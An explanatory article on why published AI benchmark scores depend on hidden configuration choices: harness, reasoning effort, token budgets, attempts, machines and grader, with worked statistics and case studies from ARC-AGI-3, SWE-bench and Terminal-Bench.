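# What published AI evaluation scores can and cannot show when the test settings are hidden

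## What lies behind a published score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals, and customers use such tables to decide what to buy. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus called benchmarks "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word", since they measure models and also influence the field's direction. Many of the scores are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published them.

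The models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. They read and write in tokens, small units of text that, according to OpenEvals' *What is model evaluation about?*, range from a single character to a whole word. Developers also bill by the token. A model cannot sit a test alone. Other software has to send it the question, collect the reply and, where the task calls for action, carry the action out. This software is the harness: it builds the model's prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. (Many sources call it a scaffold.)

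The harness is one part of the configuration, which is everything the tester fixes for a run other than the test questions: model version, harness, reasoning effort, token budget, number of attempts, machines and grader. Small changes to the configuration can change the score a lot. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company changed two harness settings.

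### One coding task, from question to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a made-up example of a task in which an agent (a model that can act step by step through a harness) has to fix a flaw that lets people log in to a website with an empty password. The task format of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, would suit this example. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four components of each Terminal-Bench task: an instruction in English, a container (a sealed-off software environment holding the files), a set of tests, and a reference solution.

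The harness first builds a prompt, the text the model receives, from the task description and usually some standing instructions. For a coding benchmark reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, the company told the model, among other things, to avoid creating excessive test files and to follow the conventions of the existing code. Even multiple-choice questions can be presented in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular software libraries each worded the prompt for the same science questions differently. The libraries' default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, ranged from 0 to 1.

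The prompt then goes to a particular version of the model on a particular company's servers, normally through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model thinks before it replies, producing reasoning tokens that developers usually bill for and often hide from the user. Customers can control how much it thinks by choosing a reasoning effort, such as low, high or max, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for people unsure which level to run. More effort generally brings better results at a higher cost, though the trade-off varies by subject, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments.

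To repair the login page, the model has to see the code, so it calls a tool. It writes a request, and the harness runs it in the container and returns the output. Terminus 2, the harness released alongside Terminal-Bench, requires the model to reply in a rigid format with fields for its analysis, its plan, the commands to run and whether the task is complete. Another harness may offer other tools. The container's processor and memory are settings too, since a program that needs more memory than the container has will crash even if the repair is good. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that official entries to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must not change the processor, memory or time limits.

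As the conversation grows with each command, the tester has two more choices to make. The first is whether the model can still see its earlier thinking in later steps of the task, which is called retained reasoning. Without it, the model can see that it opened a certain file but not why. The second is what to do when the conversation outgrows the space the tester allows for it. The official harness for the puzzle games mentioned above dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the login task, a harness that did this might discard the message in which the model found the faulty line. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue.

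Testers disagree about how closely to tailor a harness to the model. A standard harness stays the same for every model in a comparison, while a provider harness uses features that a model's developer built for it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle games, now runs both. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the provider harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

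The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on turns, hours or tokens. A token budget is the most tokens the model may use on one task or one reply before the harness or server stops it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports its settings for a Terminal-Bench run in unusual detail. The run used version 2.1.211 of the Claude Code harness and a named model from the Qwen series at temperature 1.0, with at most 65,536 tokens per request, five hours per attempt and three attempts per task.

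The last part is the grader, which for the login task would be a program that submits an empty password and checks that the website refuses it. Tests of this kind give the same result every time, but that result can still be wrong. Anthropic describes a fault in Terminal-Bench where the tests check for a script in a location that the instructions never specify, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. When no program can check an answer, testers often have a second language model grade it against written criteria, and someone has to choose that model too.

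Each attempt at a task either passes or fails. The usual summary is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@2 is 75%.

### "The model's score" as shorthand

The walk through the login task can be put in one line. For a fixed set of questions,

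$$S = f(M, H, B, C, G) + \varepsilon$$

where S is the score, M the model version, H the harness, B the budget (tokens, effort, time and attempts), C the machines, G the grader, and ε whatever chance adds. "The model's score" is shorthand for this, with four of the five inputs left out.

People who build and run benchmarks say much the same. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that comparing two scores means comparing two systems and not two models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, gave Fortune a similar list of what goes into a score (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*): the checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in its training), the time and computing power allowed, the harness and the grading.

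A difference between two scores reflects the models alone only if the other inputs were equal or happened not to matter. A reader also cannot correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed number of points. Gorinova and colleagues cite evidence that a harness's effect depends on the model inside it, so a harness that adds ten points to one model's score may add two to another's.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to grade all models in the same way, but it allows more flexibility in prompts and other settings that shape the answers, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. Testers can legitimately compare models under the same settings or under the settings that suit each model best, but the two comparisons measure different things.

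Even M is ambiguous, because companies sell or test model variants, which share the same or a similar name but differ in training, safeguards or settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. One has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, and the other is available on application.

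Published reports often omit too many of the test settings to be useful. Ghaderi (2026) audited well-known papers on agent benchmarks after repeatedly finding different scores listed for the same benchmark and model name. In many cases, readers could not work out why from the published material. When NIST, the US standards agency, announced its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

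### Which settings an outsider can see or change

What an incomplete report costs depends on which settings are missing. From the outside, they fall into three groups.

The developer publishes some of the settings behind a score. OpenAI published the full extra instruction it gave GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark, and it named the model that graded its rivals' answers on a health benchmark. Anyone attempting a replication, which means trying to obtain a published score again under the stated configuration, can copy these settings. But a tester may not have access to everything the developer names. For two benchmarks on the same page, OpenAI notes that the figures in the Claude Fable column come from Mythos, so a tester without approval to use Mythos cannot repeat them.

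Customers can adjust other unpublished settings themselves. OpenAI wrote under its tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", but did not name the effort level behind each score. A customer can run the test at every level on sale and see whether any of them reaches the published score, but this is expensive. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, recorded 275 million output tokens for one run of its set of benchmarks in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which gives the effort level in its title. At the list price of $40 per million, those tokens would cost about $11,000, before the cost of input.

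The third group is neither published nor adjustable. OpenAI ran its evaluations "in our research environment or via our API" and warned that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because of different system prompts (standing instructions), tools and other factors. It did not say which scores came from which place, and customers have no access to the research environment. During launch day, the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of writing software exploits changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher number reflected a reasoning level not commercially available for that model. On the launch page, OpenAI instead attributes the lower number to a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face. Both explanations may be true, but outsiders can't check either because this is OpenAI's own internal test.

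This group limits how far outsiders can check a score. Suppose a developer publishes 80%, and an outsider who has matched every known setting gets 74%, over enough attempts to make chance an unlikely cause. The six-point gap could come from a hidden system prompt, a different checkpoint, a bug in the outsider's own harness or a mistake in the published figure. Running the test another hundred times would not show which, because repetition shrinks ε but leaves the unreachable setting unchanged.

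Agreement between developers' scores and independent ones is more informative than disagreement. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, match those from independent runs. The hidden settings therefore probably matter little on that test. Their effects could also cancel out, but that seems less likely across many developers.

A black-box audit tests which model or settings a service uses solely by sending requests and studying the replies. But it examines the service as it runs today, which may not be the setup that produced the scores published at launch months earlier.

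### How much of a score is chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a slightly different sample would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of this accidental variation, is

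$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For a score of 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond it comes to √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or about 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so from roughly 69% to 81%.

The gap between two models' scores is even less certain than either score, because both scores have error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A lead of 2 points, which is four questions on this test, is less than half that standard error and may well be due to chance.

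Miller recommends a better way to compare two models, which is to take the difference between their results on each question. Models tend to miss the same questions, so this removes the variation they share. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls back to about 3.1 points. That is still too large to establish a 2-point lead. The method also requires the result on each question, but a launch table gives only totals.

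The error shrinks slowly as a test grows. By the same formula, and without the question-by-question method, a 2-point gap near 75% reaches the 95% threshold only at about 3,600 questions. This is consistent with *evalci* (2026), which reports that such gaps are frequently within the noise on benchmarks of a few thousand items. Agent benchmarks tend to be far smaller. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), and a score of 75% from one attempt at each has a standard error of 4.6 points. Repeating the tasks reduces the error from the model's run-to-run variation, but not the error from having only 89 tasks.

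Sampling error can also hide the effect of a setting. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the group could not distinguish those differences from chance.

After the launch-day changes, an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and evaluation run. Only the variation between runs is noise in the sense of chance. The checkpoint and harness are choices, so repeating the evaluation does not average out their effect on the score.

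## How much can the harness change a score?

Changing the harness can move a model's score by one point or by eighty, depending on the test, the model and the harnesses. The best-documented large effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games on which OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score by changing two settings. ARC Prize has since run a newer model in two harnesses and published the score and cost for each.

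### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

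The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model needs a moves, the model's credit for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and ARC Prize stops the model at about five times the baseline. A score of 40% could therefore come from a model that matches the baseline on 40% of the games and fails the rest, or from one that finishes every level with about 1.6 times as many moves as the baseline. A harness that makes a model waste moves lowers its score even when the model wins.

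### What the official harness threw away

When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. ARC Prize had deliberately given every model the same short system prompt and no tools. It had earlier hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried those harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that gains from an engineered harness do not carry over to unseen games. But neither of these two games was among the original three, so the gain did carry over to one of them.

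Software decides what the model sees on each turn of official testing, even though the paper describes this testing as using no harness. OpenAI looked into that software in July 2026 because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%. Its staff read some of the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn.

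The 175,000-character limit on the conversation made this worse. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures. ARC Prize mentions a level that takes about 50 moves. On a level like that, the model's opening experiments would drop out of the conversation before it finished.

OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an obvious interest in the result and tested only on the public games, but neither setting contains any information about them. It gave no score for either setting alone, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

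The finding casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found that the models noticed what a key did without forming a theory of the game, mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger, and beat levels without learning from them. The post treats all three as weaknesses in the models, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily show at least the first and third. Both official scores come from the standard harness, so it is unknown how much of the pattern the harness caused.

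### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, in the standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, its provider harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider harness | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
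| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's headline figures are the best score in each harness, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the provider harness, which come from different effort levels. At matching effort levels, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Scores varied by 45 points across effort levels in the standard harness but by only three in the provider harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% also mixes the effect of a new model with that of a new harness.

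One odd result in the table is that Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain this, but its system prompt suggests a possible cause. According to the prompt in the April paper, the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. With reasoning switched off, a model has to do any thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

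Chance may also have contributed to the 17.7-point difference between none and low. ARC Prize's testing policy says it reports a single run, not an average of several. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error of the gap between two such scores on 55 games could be as large as 8 points. The difference is about twice that, but these two scores are also the most surprising pair in a table of twelve results. The gap between the harnesses is much too large and consistent for chance to explain.

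Oddly, more reasoning also often cost less. In the provider harness, the cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, and in the standard harness, the run at max effort was the cheapest. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move means paying again to send the conversation so far. All twelve runs still cost well over the testing policy's $10,000 cap for a semi-private run.

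### One model, two harnesses, on other benchmarks

Changing the harness had produced large score gaps before ARC-AGI-3 existed, though for models that their developers have since replaced. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from real software projects, by up to 11 percentage points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed by up to 15 points. Epoch AI judged the harness to be the biggest single influence on SWE-bench Verified performance and thought harnesses mattered most for weaker models.

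In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs the same models in several harnesses, found even larger gaps on a small version of the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair, and 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures.

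They also cite Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. In the standard harness, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the harness therefore raised one model's score by 9.5 points, almost twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place.

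Even the interface a harness uses to reach a model can change the score, as it did for OpenAI on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI noted that the Chinese developer MiniMax had reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the generic format that most providers support on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations. For OpenAI's newer API, the reported gain on SWE-bench Verified was at most 3%.

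Comparisons like these show that large effects occur, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people tend to write up the surprising cases. The harnesses also came from different teams and differed in many ways at once, so we cannot tell which difference caused the 34-point gap.

### Separating the model from the harness

Zhang and colleagues defend a more general claim. When models of similar strength work on long tasks, they argue, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model does. To test this, they split the variance of a table of scores S, with one row per model and one column per harness, into three parts:

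$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\big(\operatorname{E}_H[S]\big)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_H\big(\operatorname{E}_M[S]\big)}_{\text{harness}}+\text{interaction}$$

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores, with each average taken over all the harnesses. The harness part is likewise the variance of the harnesses' averages over all the models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is large when particular models suit particular harnesses.

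*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. These are its scores for two models in two harnesses, OpenHands and Pi, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, rounded to whole percentages.

| | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 30 | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 60 | 54.5 |
| Average | 53 | 45 | 49 |

Claude scores higher than GPT in OpenHands but lower in Pi. Averaged over the two harnesses, Claude is 5.5 points below the overall average of 49 and GPT is 5.5 above, which gives a variance of 5.5², or about 30. The OpenHands average is 4 points above 49 and the Pi average is 4 below, which gives 16. If the model and harness effects simply added up, Claude in OpenHands would score 49 − 5.5 + 4 = 47.5. It scored 57, which is 9.5 points more, and the other three scores are also 9.5 points from their predicted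 values. The variance from the interaction between model and harness is therefore 9.5², or about 90. Of the total variance of 136.5, the model accounts for 22%, the harness for 12% and the interaction for 66%.

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so small leads may be due to chance. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which is less than one standard error. GPT's lead in Pi is 19 tasks, more than three standard errors. It is therefore fairly certain that the gap between these models depends on the harness, but less certain that Claude is better in OpenHands. GPT also led by 13 and 17 points in the other two harnesses that the researchers tried with both models.

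Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to handle this problem. A locked-harness design runs every model in one specified harness. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness. Claude would have led by 8 points in a test locked to OpenHands, and GPT would have led by 30 points in a test locked to Pi. A factorial design runs every model in every harness, with the same tasks, time limits and grader. The tester then reports the size of each part of the variance and how many rankings flip. Even the smallest version, with two models and two harnesses, doubles the cost of the test.

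Zhang and colleagues tested each of three models with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness kept the whole history and passed raw error messages to the model. The second compressed the history and retried failed tool calls. The third also checked the model's work at every step and could roll back to an earlier state. Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. By the formula above, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the nine scores, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, and the model for 3%.

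The study's design contributed a lot to that result. The researchers picked three models because a public leaderboard scored them almost identically, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They built the harnesses to differ, and the simplest one lacked features that finished products normally have. The harness was therefore likely to affect scores more than the model did. The researchers do not claim that the proportions are universal.

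Their count of reversed rankings is also weaker evidence than it sounds. They report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one success in 200 attempts, and the models with those leads were only tied in the first of the experiment's two runs.

### A test with finished harnesses

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) is a less favourable test for the claim. It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models in three existing harnesses on the remaining 642. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

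| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For Kimi and GLM, only one of the six differences between harnesses was statistically significant, and it was 1.7 points. But Inkling's scores differed by 7.5 points between its best and worst harness. Overall, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in outcomes and the model 2.7%.

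Those percentages are not comparable with the 88% from the earlier experiment, because Dan and colleagues split the variance of single pass-or-fail outcomes. Differences in task difficulty explained 32% of that variance and another 65% was not explained by any of the factors, which left little for the model or the harness to explain. Even a harness that matters a lot would have a small share on this measure. If one harness solved 85% of tasks and another 95%, the choice between them would explain less than 3% of the variance in single outcomes.

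The two studies can be compared by setting aside the variation due to the task and the unexplained variation, as happens when scores are averaged. Of the remaining variation in the October study, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. The earlier study found nearly the reverse.

Much of the contrast comes from which models the researchers chose. Inkling scored far below the other two, which inflates the model's share, and Zhang and colleagues limited their claim to models of comparable strength. Without Inkling, the two remaining models average 96.2% and 97.1%, and the three harnesses average between 96.3% and 97.1%, so neither the choice of model nor the choice of harness makes much difference. The October study therefore does not refute their narrow claim, but it shows that two strong models can do about equally well in three quite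 different harnesses. Scores this close to 100% also left little room for a harness to help.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small effects, with scores much further from the ceiling. It tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates were between 38% and 50%, and for a given model the harnesses differed by at most 8 points, even though one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. But all three harnesses had nearly the same system prompt and the same set of working instructions, which removed some of the usual differences. Fifty tasks are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. For one pair of harnesses with a measured gap of 2 points, the 95% interval ran from 12 points in favour of one harness to 8 points in favour of the other.

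### Where large effects come from

The largest gaps appear when a harness lacks something the model needs for the task. On ARC-AGI-3 that was memory, because a model has to discover the rules on early levels and apply them many moves later, so losing its earlier reasoning hurts its score. This loss probably matters less on most SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, because an agent can reread the code and see its own changes in the files.

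A harness can also fail to give the model feedback about errors. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task and found that models usually tried to repair an error once they received feedback about it. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 ran a command that left a program waiting forever for input. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so the model received no further output and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no file. In another harness, openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds. The model diagnosed the fault, checked that the program had already written the image, and passed. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi got stuck in a final command that never returned.

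GPT-6 Astra did well in Pi partly because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. Kimi often sent OpenHands an editing command with a required part missing, and OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. This mistake ended 48 of the 55 runs that OpenHands cut short, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, Kimi avoided the mistake and got its best score on each of the three benchmarks.

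Weaker models probably make more mistakes that a harness has to catch, which would fit both Epoch AI's remark and Inkling's results. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Claude Opus 5 is a strong model, yet it scored 27 points lower with Pi than with OpenHands, so readers can't assume that the harness has little effect on a strong model's score.

A harness can also hide differences between models by doing too much of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own test, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data source. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. A Claude model and a Kimi model both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those steps to the models and graded the records against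 the correct ones, because the original grader had mostly checked their format. Both changes were needed to separate eight models that had been nearly indistinguishable, and whose scores now ranged from 0.974 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

So a small difference between two models' scores can come from the harness. The same researchers found that switching among tau-bench's four built-in harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267 on that scale and also changed the ranking of models.

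### Equal terms or the product customers get?

After OpenAI published its result, people argued about which harness a benchmark should use. ARC Prize favours a standard harness because it compares all models through the same simple interface. The foundation wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It believes such a system should be able to solve the games without special help. Epoch AI adds that testers who customise the harness for each model risk tuning it to the benchmark.

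ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, so that score doesn't measure a model's ability. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% with a custom harness that managed its memory. A reader can't tell how much of that gain would carry over to other tasks without knowing which games the researchers used and what the harness contained.

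OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its own products supply it. A test that removes this reasoning measures the models in a condition that customers of those products never meet. It is also doubtful that the standard harness treated companies equally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it had, the same rules handicapped OpenAI more than Anthropic. The comparison with people is also unequal, because human players remember why they made their last move.

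François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings that any customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition. Chollet acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he was willing to accept it if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

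Labels alone are not enough to tell which scores are comparable. The Decoder reported OpenAI's 38.3% alongside Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the public games, and official scores come from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper, but its current testing policy describes them as harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the April description.

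ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both harnesses, which is probably the best available answer because the two scores serve different readers. Readers who want to know how models perform with the same minimal support need the standard score, while those deciding what to build with OpenAI's API need the other one. The drawback of the second score is that it depends on stored reasoning that neither customers nor ARC Prize can read.

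A provider's own harness is not necessarily the best one for its model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands beat it by 8 points. OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of the three.

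## How much do token budgets, reasoning effort and extra attempts change a score?

Even in a harness that suits it well, a model's score can depend on when the tester makes it stop. In October 2026, Induction Labs gave agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 long tasks. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three levels. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200, so Claude's lead grew from about 20 points to about 29.

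### Four things called "more compute"

When people write that a model did better with "more compute", they may mean any of four changes. The tester may have raised the reasoning effort, raised the token budget, allowed repeated submissions, or run parallel attempts. With repeated submissions, the model can submit another answer during the same run and can still see its earlier work. In parallel attempts, the model starts the task from scratch several times, each time without access to its other attempts.

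These settings can work against each other. If the token budget stays the same, higher reasoning effort leaves room for fewer replies, and ten parallel attempts get a tenth of the tokens each. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard coding tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 tokens, the model solved 73% of the tasks by reasoning alone, 78% with several separate attempts, and 93% when it could try, get feedback and revise. With only 1,000 tokens, separate attempts did best at 80%, and the feedback loop fell to 58%, presumably because it left little room for revision. The test set is small, but the 35-point drop still amounts to about five tasks.

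### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The most detailed evidence on budgets comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All ran in the same simple harness with compaction, at high reasoning effort, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model made five runs at every task without feedback and five in which the harness told it after each submission whether the answer was right.

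The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They are so large because they count input as well as output. For example, an agent that makes 50 requests, each carrying a 100,000-token conversation, uses 5 million tokens even if it writes very little. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which had budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens and a partly different set of models.

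They did not rerun everything at each budget. They recorded how many tokens a run had used when it first reached its best score, and drew the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where N is the number of runs, s is the credit that run i finally earned (1 or 0 on most of the benchmarks), and κ is the token count at which it earned it. The indicator **1** equals one if that count is within the budget t and zero otherwise.

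Suppose a model makes four runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. One solves its task after 200,000 tokens, another after 900,000 and another after 4 million, while the last never does. Plotted against the token budget, the success rate is zero below 200,000 tokens, then rises to 25% at that point, 50% at 900,000 and 75% at 4 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would publish a score of 50%, while one who stopped at 5 million would publish 75% for the same model on the same tasks.

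Reading the score at 1 million tokens off a 10-million-token run assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller cap, but a model told about that cap might have answered sooner. The curve also cannot fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their cap with the score at the budget that testers of each benchmark typically publish. Where published budgets covered a range, they used the upper end.

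| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
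| HealthBench Hard | medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins show how much the gain varied between models. On the first two benchmarks, the margin is nearly as large as the gain, so 12 points is a poor prediction of any particular model's gain. The FrontierMath figure is even less reliable because it is based on 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks.

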